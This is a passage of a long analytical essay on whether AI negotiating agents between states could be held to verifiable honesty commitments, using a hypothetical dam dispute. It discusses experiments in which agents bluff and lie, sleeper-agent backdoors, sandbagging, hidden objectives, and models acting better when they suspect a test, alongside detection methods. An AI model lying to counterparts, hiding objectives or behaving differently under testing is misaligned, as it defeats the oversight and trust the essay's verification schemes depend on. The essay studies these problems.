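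Showing agents the record left the overall rate of false declarations largely unchanged but reduced betrayals, which were rare (at most a few hundred cases). It also seems to have helped the group. The share of games that ended with the biosphere exhausted fell from 13% to none, and when lying was not expressly allowed, the amount of biosphere left at the end rose from 40% to 54%. The amount of fighting stayed about the same.

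The record did little to make speakers more truthful, at least about threats. Bhandary and colleagues' agents bluffed heavily in front of neighbours who could look up their bluffs, whereas a defender in Sartori's model avoids bluffing when the penalty is large enough. This evidence is limited in two ways. First, the agents declared attacks one turn ahead, and some will have changed their minds when the situation changed, so the 44% is an upper estimate of lying. Changed plans are a weaker explanation for the jump to 65%, since permission to lie shouldn't make agents change their plans more often. Second, speakers are deterred by knowing that others can see their record, but each agent was shown its neighbours' truthfulness and may not have inferred that its neighbours could see its own.

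There is better evidence that agents judge others by their past. *The Resistance: Avalon* is a party game in which players choose teams for missions while some of them secretly work against the group. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five agents played 188 games, with roles drawn at random each time, and kept their notes about one another between games. They picked players with good reputations for teams 46% more often. Reputations also depended on role, so the same agent could be known as "straightforward" when loyal and "subtle" when not. Similarly, a government might not assume that a model that worked honestly for one state would be honest when working for another.

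Recognising a liar and acting on it turned out to be separate skills. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate a series of projects. Each project had five issues with four options apiece, and a deal needed four votes out of five. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail and had to disguise its obstruction as ordinary hard bargaining. If it voted no, the other four all had to vote yes for a deal to pass.

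Each agent kept only a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the other parties, not transcripts of earlier negotiations, and updated the scores after every project. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of updating. In the first, the agent counted good and bad conduct, such as keeping to a compromise or dropping an endorsement without explanation, and a fixed formula turned the counts into a score. Older evidence counted for less. If the discounted good evidence added up to 3 and the bad to 1, the score was (3 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 2), or about .67. In the second, the agent scored the others on five measures the researchers chose, and in the third, it used criteria it chose itself.

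Agents identified the saboteur within a few projects, and the counting method did so reliably in every condition. But agents given only the scores did not reach agreement significantly more often than agents without them. Agreement rose, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the instructions also explained how to use the scores in making and voting on proposals. The models were small and fairly recent, including GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

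This matters for deterrence because the penalty for lying consists entirely of what hearers do next. If the upstream state also negotiates through an AI agent, that agent might accurately record that its counterpart lied about the air force and still treat its threats much as before. The downstream ministry could then expect a small C despite the record. The upstream ministry could easily fix this by writing the response into its agent's instructions, but it would have to think of doing so. The saboteur in this experiment was also following orders and couldn't reform, so the results are only about hearers and don't show whether an agent that could choose would have behaved better once the others had found it out.

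### Honesty from one version to the next

If successive versions of a model behave alike, other governments can learn something about a new version from an old one's record, and retiring an agent hides less. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' scores allow a rough comparison. The last column below averages all the games in which at least one side was uninformed.

| Model | Seller, when only the seller knows both limits | Buyer, when only the buyer knows both limits | Average |
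|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.37 |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are almost indistinguishable, so a trader who had learned what to expect from the first would have been about right about the second. The two Claude models differ a little more, but Opus models are larger than Sonnet models, so the gap reflects a change in size as well as version. GPT-5.2 was also the judge, and it may have rated a style of talk close to its own more favorably.

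A gap of this size is small compared with the change retraining can cause. When only the seller knew both limits, the five models, from three developers, scored between 1.04 and 1.25 for honesty as sellers, a spread of 0.21. Training Qwen3-8B to sell well lowered its score in the same situation by up to 0.72. Such training changes a model's weights but need not change its name. The upstream government probably most needs to know what its neighbour has trained a new agent to do since the developer released it, which the version number would not show.

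In the crisis games, earlier models were only a partial guide to their successors. Payne found that the newer models' styles resembled those of their predecessors in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments he ran with Alloui-Cros, with Google's model ruthless and OpenAI's restrained. But the resemblance failed near the end of a game, where it would have mattered most. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated slightly more in the tournaments when matches were likely to end soon, while its GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in the crisis games when the end was near. The games are too different for this to count as a measured change between versions, but anyone who had relied on the good record of OpenAI's earlier models would have been caught off guard, as Gemini was.

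GPT-5.2's results also show the risk of comparing versions by a single score. Its actions matched its signals three times out of four in Payne's simulation, but it mostly misled the other side when it haggled over rice. A model's behavior may well differ more between two situations than between two versions in the same situation, so a government would need tests that closely resemble the dam talks to tell whether an update had changed anything important.

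### Lies that nobody quite ordered

The experiments so far leave out the people who send the agent. Köbis and colleagues studied them in 2025, and *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) summarises their findings. People asked for more dishonesty when they could set an AI agent a broad goal, or show it examples to learn from, than when they had to spell out each action. Machine agents were also substantially more likely than human ones to carry out fully unethical instructions. A 2021 article by Köbis and colleagues suggested that people might like delegating to AI because it lets them benefit from misconduct while keeping their distance from it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments with the same result, probably the same ones, and predicts that dishonest behaviour will increase as people delegate more, partly because developers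 build AI systems to please their users.

Suppose the downstream ministry tells its agent to get the filling of the dam delayed until July and lets it choose the arguments. The agent, which the ministry has trained to get good terms, invents the strike orders. Nobody in the ministry ordered a lie, and the foreign minister can truthfully say so. This excuse is better than blaming a malfunction because it is accurate, but the agent still did roughly what its training and instructions made likely. If the upstream government accepts the excuse, ministries will learn to give their agents goals instead of instructions.

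That gives the upstream government another reason to refuse excuses. It might also judge a ministry that gives its agent only goals more likely to mislead than one that sets limits. These inferences go beyond the evidence, because the people Köbis and colleagues studied were individuals acting for themselves. A foreign ministry has lawyers, written instructions and colleagues who may object. These could make it more careful than a person alone with a machine, or could spread responsibility so thinly that nobody feels it.

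A single line permitting Bhandary and colleagues' agents to lie raised their rate of false declarations from 44% to 65%. An explicit ban on lying would presumably lower the 44% rate, but the researchers didn't test one, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

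## Whether an adversary would believe an honesty commitment

Suppose the downstream ministry has signed an honesty commitment, and its agent warns that the air force will strike if filling starts before July. An analyst in the upstream government has to tell her minister how seriously to take the warning. Her file shows that the approved version of the agent is running, that the agent wrote the warning itself and that it has never lied in a test. But the file covers only the agent, so she still has to judge how likely the air force is to strike if filling starts early.

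### An honest speaker with a false briefing

The ministry may have lied to its own agent. Governments have done this to human envoys. One of the best-documented cases comes from the days before the Bay of Pigs landing, the failed invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles.

On 11 April 1961, C. Tracy Barnes, a senior CIA official, advised the White House on how to answer questions about American involvement (Barnes 1961). He warned that the press would take anything short of a flat denial as a yes. If a denial wasn't feasible, he suggested saying that there had been many allegations of American support, "all of which have been denied and none of which have been proved". An agent bound by the commitment sketched for the dam talks could say something like that, because it is misleading but arguably true. If the other side then asked directly whether the United States was supporting the exiles,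 the agent would have to answer truthfully or decline, and Barnes expected the press to take a refusal as a yes.

A CIA planning paper of 12 April, published in the same State Department volume as Barnes's memorandum, included a plan for an outright lie. Shortly after the first air strikes, a Cuban pilot would land a B-26 bomber in Miami and claim that he and two other crews had defected from Fidel Castro's air force and shot up its aircraft on the ground before leaving. Secretary of State Dean Rusk attended the White House meeting that day at which the CIA presented the plan.

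On the morning of 15 April the CIA's exile pilots bombed Cuban airfields. That afternoon Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told a General Assembly committee that, according to his information, Cuban air force defectors had carried out the raids and then landed in Florida to seek asylum. The next day he cabled Rusk and Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, that there were clear signs the bombers had come from outside Cuba. He wrote that his answers to the Cuban foreign minister had been "hastily concocted in Department", and that he had revised them on the assumption that the attackers were defectors inside Cuba. He could not understand why nobody had warned him.

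Stevenson therefore didn't lie about the bombers, and he would have passed a test of sincerity that afternoon. His other statements are harder to classify. A few days earlier, officials had told him in general terms that an operation against Cuba was coming, but he still assured the committee that President Kennedy opposed using American territory to mount an offensive against a foreign government. That may have been literally defensible, since the invasion force sailed from Nicaragua.

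A government gains more from giving its envoy a false briefing when other states trust that envoy. Stevenson had twice run for president and was respected abroad, so the cover story probably sounded more credible coming from him than it would have from the CIA. If verification makes an AI agent more believable than any ambassador, its ministry has more to gain by deceiving it.

The fourth clause of the commitment, which binds the officials who brief the agent and requires the agent to name its source, would have helped only a little in 1961. Stevenson could have named the State Department, but the story came from the CIA, and whoever drafted his answers may have believed it too. The clause would have to require tracing a claim back to the office that first made it.

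Outsiders exposed the story by comparing it with other facts. Kenworthy (1961), in *U.S. Avoiding Questions On Cuba Bombing Details*, asked how the leader of the exiles' council in New York could have known about the raids in advance if the pilots had decided on them only the previous Thursday. Castro challenged Kennedy to produce the pilots at the United Nations. Neither of these required examining Stevenson, and examining him would have suggested that the story was true.

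### Who controls what the agent sees

Stevenson discovered the deception within about a day because he came across contrary evidence while preparing a rebuttal. An AI agent might never come across such evidence, because its developer chose the text it learned from and the ministry chooses what it reads afterwards. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AI systems as in "a very vulnerable epistemic position" because people control so much of their memories and sensory inputs. Developers also routinely test models with invented situations, so a model has good reason to doubt what it is told, even by people who mean well.

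Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, works on how a company could make promises that its own models would believe. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) sets out a detailed policy for doing this. A company would choose a special pair of markers and promise never to put a deliberate falsehood between them, apart from a few declared exceptions. It would log each use of the markers and filter them out of everything that ordinary users type. A designated officer would report publicly every quarter on whether the company had kept to the policy, and the company would promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers.

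A foreign ministry could set up something similar for briefings, with a marked channel that only named officials can use. The obvious weakness is that the ministry would be policing itself. The upstream analyst would want a neutral auditor to hold the log, so that officials couldn't quietly remove an entry after a lie was exposed.

The marked channel also conflicts with testing. Testers can check an agent's honesty by giving it invented briefings, but an agent that knows its briefings may be invented has less reason to rely on the real ones. Forethought mainly proposes keeping the markers out of experiments. If a ministry did that, its agent could tell real talks from tests, and an agent trained in bad faith could be honest only in the tests. If the testers also used the markers, the channel would no longer guarantee the agent anything.

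An honest agent that knows its briefings might be false should speak more cautiously. Redwood Research points out that telling a model that some of its information is false, without saying which parts, leaves it uncertain rather than deceived. Such an agent could truthfully say "the defence ministry has told me that orders exist", but it shouldn't say "orders exist". The first statement is easier for the analyst to interpret because the agent is clearly vouching only for having received the report.

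Whether the two governments could verify the contents of the briefings depends on the subject. To verify the reservoir's level, they could jointly seal a gauge that sends its readings straight to the agent. To verify a strike order, the commander of the air force could sign it digitally, and software could check the signature before the agent read the order. Redwood Research knows of no cryptographic scheme that a language model could check unaided, so the agent would depend on outside software, which would have to be protected from tampering. The secure hardware that checks the agent could probably check that software too.

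A valid signature would prove that the commander signed the document the agent read, but not that the squadrons received the same order or that he didn't cancel it an hour later. To rule out either possibility, the upstream government would have to see the air force's own communications, which no air force would allow. Intentions are even harder to verify. If the agent says that the government will strike, the best evidence anyone can give it is a minister's word, and the cabinet may not have decided. Bluffs are claims about intentions, so verified briefings would help least with the lies that matter most in Sartori's model.

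### What testing can miss

The ministry might instead have trained the agent to lie only in rare circumstances. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that a model can keep this kind of conditional behaviour even after standard safety training.

Testing alone is a weak defence against an agent that lies only rarely. If an agent lies in one of every ten thousand situations, a run of 10,000 tests has a 37% chance of finding nothing, and the testers would need about 30,000 clean results to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower. These figures also assume that the tests resemble the talks, but a ministry that wanted to hide a lie would choose circumstances that the testers were unlikely to think of.

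Researchers have therefore tried to detect lies by examining a model's internal activity while it speaks. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. When set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chat replies, the classifier caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies in their test sets, including cases in which the model concealed insider trading. It is less useful when lies are rare. If an agent makes a thousand statements and one is a lie, the classifier will probably catch the lie but also flag about ten true statements, so a flagged statement has only about a 9% chance of being a lie. The researchers judged that the method was not yet a robust defence.

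Later tests were less encouraging. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 70,000 honest and dishonest answers from four models with public weights. The detection methods the team tried consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially when the conversation alone couldn't show whether the model was lying. The dam threat is such a case, because the sentence "the air force will strike" reads the same whether or not the agent knows of any orders.

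Efforts to make models honest have had mixed results, as have efforts to catch them lying. In late 2025, Anthropic researchers found that general honesty training, combined with instructions to be honest, raised the share of honest answers from about a quarter to about two thirds across a varied set of models that lied. That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported a much larger improvement. Training reduced the share of test cases in which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models' output also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that models behave better when they take a situation to be a test, so some of the improvement may disappear in real negotiations.

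The developers in these studies wanted honest models, whereas a ministry that had trained its agent to lie would be working against the testers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) comes closer to that situation. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Hiding an ability is different from lying, but an inspector would face much the same problem with a ministry that had something to hide.

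Methods will improve, but so will the models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that building AI systems to refuse requests that would violate international agreements is probably feasible for systems like those of 2024 after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. The outlook for honesty may be somewhat better, since it is narrower than obeying every agreement. Even so, a commitment that the analyst can check this year could become uncheckable when the ministry upgrades its agent.

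### What inspection gives away

Examining the agent more closely helps the upstream government judge its honesty, but also reveals more information that could help that government in the negotiation. Suppose the downstream state would accept a flow of as little as 30 cubic metres a second and the upstream state could release up to 50. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near 40. If inspectors find the figure of 30 in the agent's briefing, the upstream negotiators can hold out for something close to it, and the downstream state loses nearly 10 cubic metres a second each time they negotiate.

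A copy of the agent would be useful to the upstream side's negotiators even without the briefing. They could rehearse against it thousands of times to find out which openings make it concede. The models in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' haggling experiments tended to concede to extreme opening offers, and a rival who knew that about an agent would start with an absurd demand. Rehearsal might also reveal wordings that cause the agent to disclose secrets.

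Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe the same dilemma for weapons. An arrangement open enough to prove that a state is complying may also reveal enough to help its rival attack it. If no level of openness satisfies both sides, they make no agreement. Fear of such exposure can be well founded. In early 1999 it emerged that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, which gave other governments a reason to suspect inspectors.

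Limiting the inspection protects secrets, but it also makes the inspection less effective. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not. An upstream government allowed only to ask the agent questions would be in the fourth team's position.

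A neutral host could ease the trade-off somewhat. The downstream ministry would deliver its agent to a laboratory in a third country, the upstream government would send its test questions there, and the laboratory would report how often the agent had asserted something false. The upstream side would never hold the weights. Even short answers can leak secrets, though. If the upstream government could ask yes-or-no questions about the real briefing, six would be enough to identify a whole-number limit between 0 and 63, since each answer halves the range. The host would therefore have to test the agent only on invented briefings and keep the real one out of the laboratory. This should work reasonably well for honesty, because the tests concern how the agent treats whatever information it has.

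Both governments would then depend on the host, which could leak the model, favour one side or be hacked. The secure hardware that shows which model is running could partly remedy this by running only test programs that both governments had approved and hiding the other data involved from them and the host. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects basic versions of this to be available soon but doubts that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. It also emphasises that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. However, a state with secrets would be especially reluctant to grant that access.

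### Equipment that both sides must trust

The analyst also has to consider whether to trust the checking equipment. The downstream ministry may have altered the chip that reports which model is running, or the chip may come from a company in a country allied with the downstream state. Baker and colleagues looked for methods that would work against states determined to conceal violations. They describe untrusted suppliers as a severe security problem for checks built into AI chips, and warn that governments might have to replace chips that turn out to be insecure.

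They think states could eventually verify such agreements with confidence, and they outline a plausible answer to each way of cheating they identified. But they expect states to be able to get around the hardware checks until there is substantial progress on a list of unsolved problems, such as how to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a similar timetable. Most of the methods it describes would need years of research and development. One exception is a tamper-resistant processor attached to existing AI chips, which engineers could probably design and test in less than two years. The dam talks would need only a few servers, so guards and cameras could handle more of the verification, but they wouldn't make a compromised chip any easier to spot.

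Arms control specialists have faced the same difficulty with radiation detectors. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative to let the agency confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from nuclear weapons. A detector's full readings would have revealed secrets of weapon design, so engineers placed a barrier between the detector and the inspectors. The inspectors would see only a red or green light for each agreed question, such as whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than a set amount of it.

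The barrier protected the owner's secrets but made the inspectors' position worse, since anyone who could rig the equipment could make the light turn green. The owner also had to be sure that nobody had hidden a transmitter inside. By 2002, after years of work, the engineers had demonstrated working equipment that both sides might trust and the lawyers had drafted a model agreement, but the three parties lacked the political will to use the equipment and ended the initiative without placing any material under it.

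Specialists have proposed having inspectors choose at random among identical devices. Suppose the downstream state builds ten, and the upstream inspectors pick one to use and three to take home and dismantle. If the downstream state doctors one device, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it. If it doctors two, the chance that the inspectors use one without finding the other rises to about 13%. That is the highest chance the state can achieve, but there is also a 53% risk that the inspectors will dismantle a doctored device and discover the fraud. These figures assume that dismantling a doctored device always reveals the tampering, which is less certain for a modern chip than for a radiation detector.

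The comparison is also limited because physicists could agree on what weapons-grade plutonium is and choose a threshold for it, while nobody has an equivalent threshold for an honest agent. Baker and colleagues argue that, for AI rules in general, even if inspectors can prove that a model scored below some number on a test, someone still has to show that the test measures what governments care about. The upstream inspectors could know for certain that the agent passed 30,000 honesty tests and still be unsure whether it would tell the truth about the air force.

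### Evidence short of proof

The analyst can still use the inspection even if it doesn't prove the warning is true, because she already acts on uncertain evidence. She needs to know how much more likely a true warning is to pass the inspection than a bluff.

Suppose she starts with even odds that the strike warning is a bluff. She estimates that a true warning would pass the inspection 95% of the time, and that a bluff would pass 40% of the time, because the ministry might have fooled the testers or lied to the agent. Out of 200 such warnings, 95 of the 100 true ones would pass, and so would 40 of the 100 bluffs. So if the warning passes, the chance that it is a bluff is 40 in 135, or about 30%.

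The table shows how this affects deterrence under the rule derived earlier from Sartori's example. If a share b of threats are bluffs, a threat deters challengers that value the issue below .2(1 − b)/(1 + b). All the probabilities are illustrative.

| What the analyst learns | Chance that the warning is a bluff | Share of challengers that the warning deters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 7% |
| The warning passes one check | 30% | 11% |
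| It passes two independent checks | 15% | 15% |
| It fails one check | 92% | 1% |
| The ministry refuses inspection | 60% | 5% |

Without an inspection, an upstream government that values early filling at .10 would go ahead, because it would expect to gain .025. After a single successful check, it would expect to lose about .006, so it would wait. A check that two in five bluffs would pass is therefore enough to change the decision of a government with a modest interest in the issue.

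The last row assumes that 60% of truthful ministries and 90% of bluffing ones would refuse inspection. Nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, but for the upstream analyst it is only weak evidence of a bluff, because a truthful ministry also has a water limit to hide.

The second check is useful only if it can fail in a different way from the first. A false briefing that would get past the first round of agent tests would also get past a second, so the analyst should stay near 30% however many rounds she orders. Interviewing the officials who write the briefings would be better, because a ministry that has fooled the testers would have to fool the interviewers separately.

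The figure of 40% would also change once the ministry understood the inspection. Suppose the inspection catches nine lying agents out of ten but no false briefings. Bluffs would pass about 40% of the time if the ministry used false briefings for roughly a third of them. If the ministry learned how well the inspection caught lying agents, it would stop training its agent to lie and bluff only through false briefings. Its bluffs would then pass 95% of the time, as often as its true warnings, so an agent passing the inspection would leave the analyst at 50%, where she began. She would learn more from another intercepted message, like the one that exposed the original lie, than from any further test of the agent.

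## Whether a state would give up the option to lie

Even a perfect inspection is useful only if some state agrees to it, and a state that sends a negotiator that can't lie gives something up. Extending the worked example in *The Might of the Pen* gives a rough estimate of how much, but the figures here are not Sartori's results.

With an agent that can't lie, the downstream state concedes everything it values below .20. It can no longer bluff over issues of middling value or make the threats it used to carry out only to protect its credibility. Averaged over all disputes, it loses a little over .001 this way, but its warnings deter slightly more challengers, which gains it about .0055.

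| How the upstream government treats warnings | Downstream state's average payoff per dispute | Upstream state's average payoff per dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Usually believes them, because of reputation | .220 | .210 |
| Ignores them | .205 | .225 |
| Knows that every one is true | .224 | .228 |

A state that others already believe therefore gains only about .004 per dispute by binding itself, compared with about .019 for a state that nobody believes. When a trusted neighbour binds itself, the upstream state gains .018, more than four times what the neighbour gains. This is because the neighbour stops fighting over minor issues and gives way.

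Averages hide the moments when the commitment is hard to keep. A minister whose stake in this spring's issue is .17 is about .019 worse off if the agent can't make a threat, so a government might sign the commitment in winter and regret it by April. The upstream government may also press more small claims once it knows that its neighbour can't bluff, much as rivals kept pushing against a predictably restrained GPT-5.2 in Payne's crisis games.

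The example also assumes that war does equal damage to both sides. Suppose the damage to the downstream state would be .45 instead of .10, and the upstream government doesn't know this. A downstream government that values the issue at .80 would give way if attacked. Bluffing would gain it about .144 (.18 × .80), against an expected loss of about .020. The net gain of .12 is roughly thirty times what an ordinary state gains per dispute from binding itself. The option to bluff is worth most to a secretly weak state, which therefore has the strongest reason to refuse an honest agent.

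### How a state might bind itself

States sometimes benefit from limiting their own choices. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an extreme case, in which powerful AI might give the United States overwhelming superiority. Rivals who feared for their survival might attack before that happened, so Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten its rivals' existence.

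Patell and Guest sort costly signals by when the state bears the cost and whether the cost depends on its conduct. A state ties its hands if it bears a cost only when it breaks its word, such as the loss of its reputation. It bears sunk costs immediately and installment costs later, whatever it does. With reducible costs, the state pays in advance and recovers some of the money by keeping its promise. Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which remove the forbidden option altogether. They then list measures that could put these ideas into practice and call the last three speculative.

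| Measure | What the United States would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Give steady assurances through official and unofficial channels | Assurances cost nothing, and superiority might change its aims |
| Model specifications | Write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave | Training doesn't reliably make systems comply |
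| Hardware controls | Use controls on chips to keep threatening abilities out of AI systems | The technology may take several years, and general research ability could still produce weapons |
| Appointments | Put people with a record of restraint in charge | Foreign governments may not notice the record, and power may change the person |
| Internal rules | Audit any removal of a model's safeguards and limit access to the altered model | Breaking the rules costs little |
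| Special Access Programs, which protect the most secret weapons | Report more to Congress and promise to use AI-derived weapons only against aggression | The promise may tell rivals that such weapons are coming |
| War powers | Consult Congress before a first strike and tighten the reporting of covert action | Earlier bills failed, and a law might not cover a fast attack without soldiers |
| Escrow | Leave money or AI chips with a third party, which keeps them if the promise fails | The gains from dominance may be larger, and a dominant state could seize the assets back |
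| Active shields | Build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Rivals must know that there are no ordinary weapons in reserve |
| Automatic degradation | Install a trigger that disables key American assets after an American first strike | A false alarm or a tampered sensor could set it off |

Patell and Guest doubt that any single measure would be enough, but think several together might reassure rivals who are uncertain about American power and intentions. The measures would probably fail if rivals were sure that the United States was about to gain superiority and wanted to use it against them.

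This follows from their formal model. If the United States would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain from dominance, it makes the promise and keeps it, whether it is restrained or aggressive. The rival is safe but still doesn't know which type it faces. In the basic version of the model, a promise can never show that a state is restrained, because an aggressive state has a strong incentive to make the same promise and wait.

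This applies to an honesty commitment too. A ministry that intends to lie benefits from looking honest, so its signature alone should not reassure the upstream government. But the penalty for breaking an honesty commitment can be much smaller than the one required in Patell and Guest's case, where the prize may be dominance over every rival. In Sartori's example, an expected loss of .033 is enough to stop bluffing.

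### What silence gives away

An agent that can't lie can still refuse to answer, but the other side can learn from a refusal. Suppose the upstream government asks about strike orders, and three answers are equally likely: the air force has firm orders, it has orders that need a cabinet vote, or it has no orders. The chance that it would strike if filling started early is 90% in the first case, 50% in the second and 10% in the third. The downstream ministry wants its neighbour to think a strike is likely.

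If the agent refused to answer in all three cases, the upstream government would put the chance at 50%. A ministry with firm orders does better by having the agent say so. A refusal then rules out firm orders, and the estimate after a refusal falls to 30%. A ministry whose orders need a vote now does better by admitting it. Only a ministry with no orders still refuses, so the upstream government puts the chance at 10% after a refusal, the same as if the agent had said no.

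Economists call this unravelling. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) applied the argument to sellers who know more than their customers. Milgrom's salesman may conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them, like an agent under the honesty commitment. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase. In Harbaugh and To's (2005) summary, people must disclose even bad news so that others don't suspect something worse.

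Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, and he suggested relaxing that assumption in later work. Suppose the ministry briefs its agent on strike orders only half the time. A refusal might then come from an agent that knows nothing, so the upstream government puts the chance of a strike at 40% instead of 10%. Verified honesty undermines this protection too, because an agent that had not been briefed could say so and be believed. That would raise the estimate to 50%, and a refusal would again mean that there were no orders.

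Unravelling is rarely complete in practice. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that silence can be safest when a speaker is unsure what its audience wants. For example, news of firm strike orders might deter the upstream government but frighten a foreign lender. Slantchev observes in *Feigning Weakness* that rival states can take the absence of a costly signal as evidence of weakness. A state that had decided to bomb the dam might welcome that mistake, because its neighbour would leave the dam undefended.

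### Refusing to answer even when the truth is harmless

Governments protect secrets from this kind of inference by neither confirming nor denying them. The policy works only if officials also follow it when they have nothing to hide. Suppose the ministry wants to keep strike orders secret, and such orders exist in 30 springs out of 100. If the agent always refuses to discuss them, a refusal leaves the upstream state's estimate at 30%. But if it says "there are none" in 60 of the 70 springs without orders, because the truth seems harmless, it refuses in only 40 springs. Orders exist in 30 of those, so a refusal raises the estimate to 75%.

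Officials who answer freedom of information requests face the same problem. The Isle of Man Government's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2017) warns that if an authority says once that it doesn't hold some information and later refuses to say, people may conclude that it now does. *When to Refuse to Confirm or Deny Holding Information*, from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates such requests, gives similar advice. It cites a tribunal ruling that refusing to confirm or deny would have little point if authorities could not do so when they held nothing. In another case, somebody had asked the Ministry of Defence about a list of advanced weapons, and the tribunal accepted that even a denial would help an enemy by reassuring it that it needed no countermeasures.

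The US Navy has followed such a policy for decades. In 1992 the United States announced that it had removed tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft. According to Nuclear Brief's *The Neither Confirm Nor Deny Policy* (2006), the Navy still ordered its personnel in 2006 not to reveal whether any particular ship carried them. The same public order stated that general policy was not to deploy them on such ships. If the Navy had answered for every ship, a later refusal to answer would have revealed something, so the order had a use even though it seemed absurd. This may soon matter, because *Neither Confirm nor Deny* (Larsen and Wirtz, 2025) treats the return of a submarine-launched nuclear cruise missile as a challenge to the policy.

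A policy of silence also depends on how the hearer responds. Some of America's allies banned nuclear weapons from their territory but wanted to keep close military ties, and they chose to "turn a blind eye" when American ships visited, according to Nuclear Brief. David Lange's government in New Zealand instead required each visiting ship to confirm that it carried no nuclear weapons. In early 1985 it turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan* when the United States would not say, as the Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* recounts. An upstream government could adopt Lange's rule and treat every refusal to answer as a no or a yes, whichever was safer to assume.

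The policy has a further drawback in the dam talks. In the three-answer example, constant silence leaves the upstream government's estimate of the chance of a strike at 50% every spring, the average of 90, 50 and 10. Silence therefore makes the downstream state look more dangerous when it has no orders, but less dangerous when it has firm ones. If the upstream government delays filling whenever it sees at least a 40% chance of a strike, silence always deters it, while truthful answers deter it in two cases out of three. If it delays only above 60%, silence never deters it, while truthful answers deter it when the orders are firm.

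The ministry therefore has to decide in advance, for each subject, whether it would rather have its agent believed or keep the secret. People find it hard to keep to such a decision, because even a minister with firm orders will want to break the silence once. An AI agent could make this easier, since the commitment could list the closed subjects and the upstream government could verify that the approved version refuses to discuss them whatever its briefing contains.

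### Choosing who speaks

A ministry might keep some freedom to lie by sending the honest agent to discuss reservoir levels and a human ambassador to discuss the air force. This division works poorly if the ministry chooses the speaker after it knows what it wants to say. Suppose half of a hundred warnings are true, and the ministry sends the agent to deliver four out of five of the true ones. It sends the ambassador with the other ten true warnings and all fifty bluffs. A warning from the ambassador then has a 50 in 60 chance of being a bluff, or about 83%. Although the ambassador may be entirely honest, the upstream government can infer from the choice of speaker that the warning is probably a bluff.

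The ministry can reduce the damage by dividing subjects between the agent and the ambassador before it has anything to say about them, and keeping to that division. The upstream government will still notice that the air force is outside the agent's remit, but it won't learn anything new each time the ambassador arrives. The two governments would also need a notice period for withdrawing a subject from the agent. If the ministry could withdraw the air force on Monday and send the ambassador on Tuesday, the upstream government would take the withdrawal as a sign that a lie was coming. If the ministry had to wait a year, the lie would come too late to affect this spring's filling.

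Patell and Guest point out that active shields would reassure rivals only if they made up a large enough part of the arsenal. An honest agent that discusses only fish and rainfall has the same weakness, because the downstream state would keep its full ability to bluff about war.

### The case for deniable agents

Many governments will want an agent that can lie, and with good reason, because they do things they don't intend to admit. American law defines covert action as activity to influence conditions abroad where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving such an action and before it begins, but in extraordinary circumstances he can inform only eight senior members. Patell and Guest warn that exceptions like this could keep Congress uninformed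 indefinitely. A government that has worked so hard to keep an operation secret will not want a negotiator that must refuse to discuss it, especially if listeners take the refusal as a yes, as Barnes expected the press to do in 1961.

Deniability can also help the government that hears the denial. The allies that ignored the Navy's silence were not fooled, and an honest answer would have forced them to choose between their own laws and their alliance. If the downstream air force had already damaged an empty pumping station, the upstream government might prefer a vague denial to an admission that would push it into a war. Nobody needs to believe such a denial, so losing credibility by lying matters much less. This is a serious difficulty for honesty commitments, because both reputation and verification depend on the speaker wanting to be believed.

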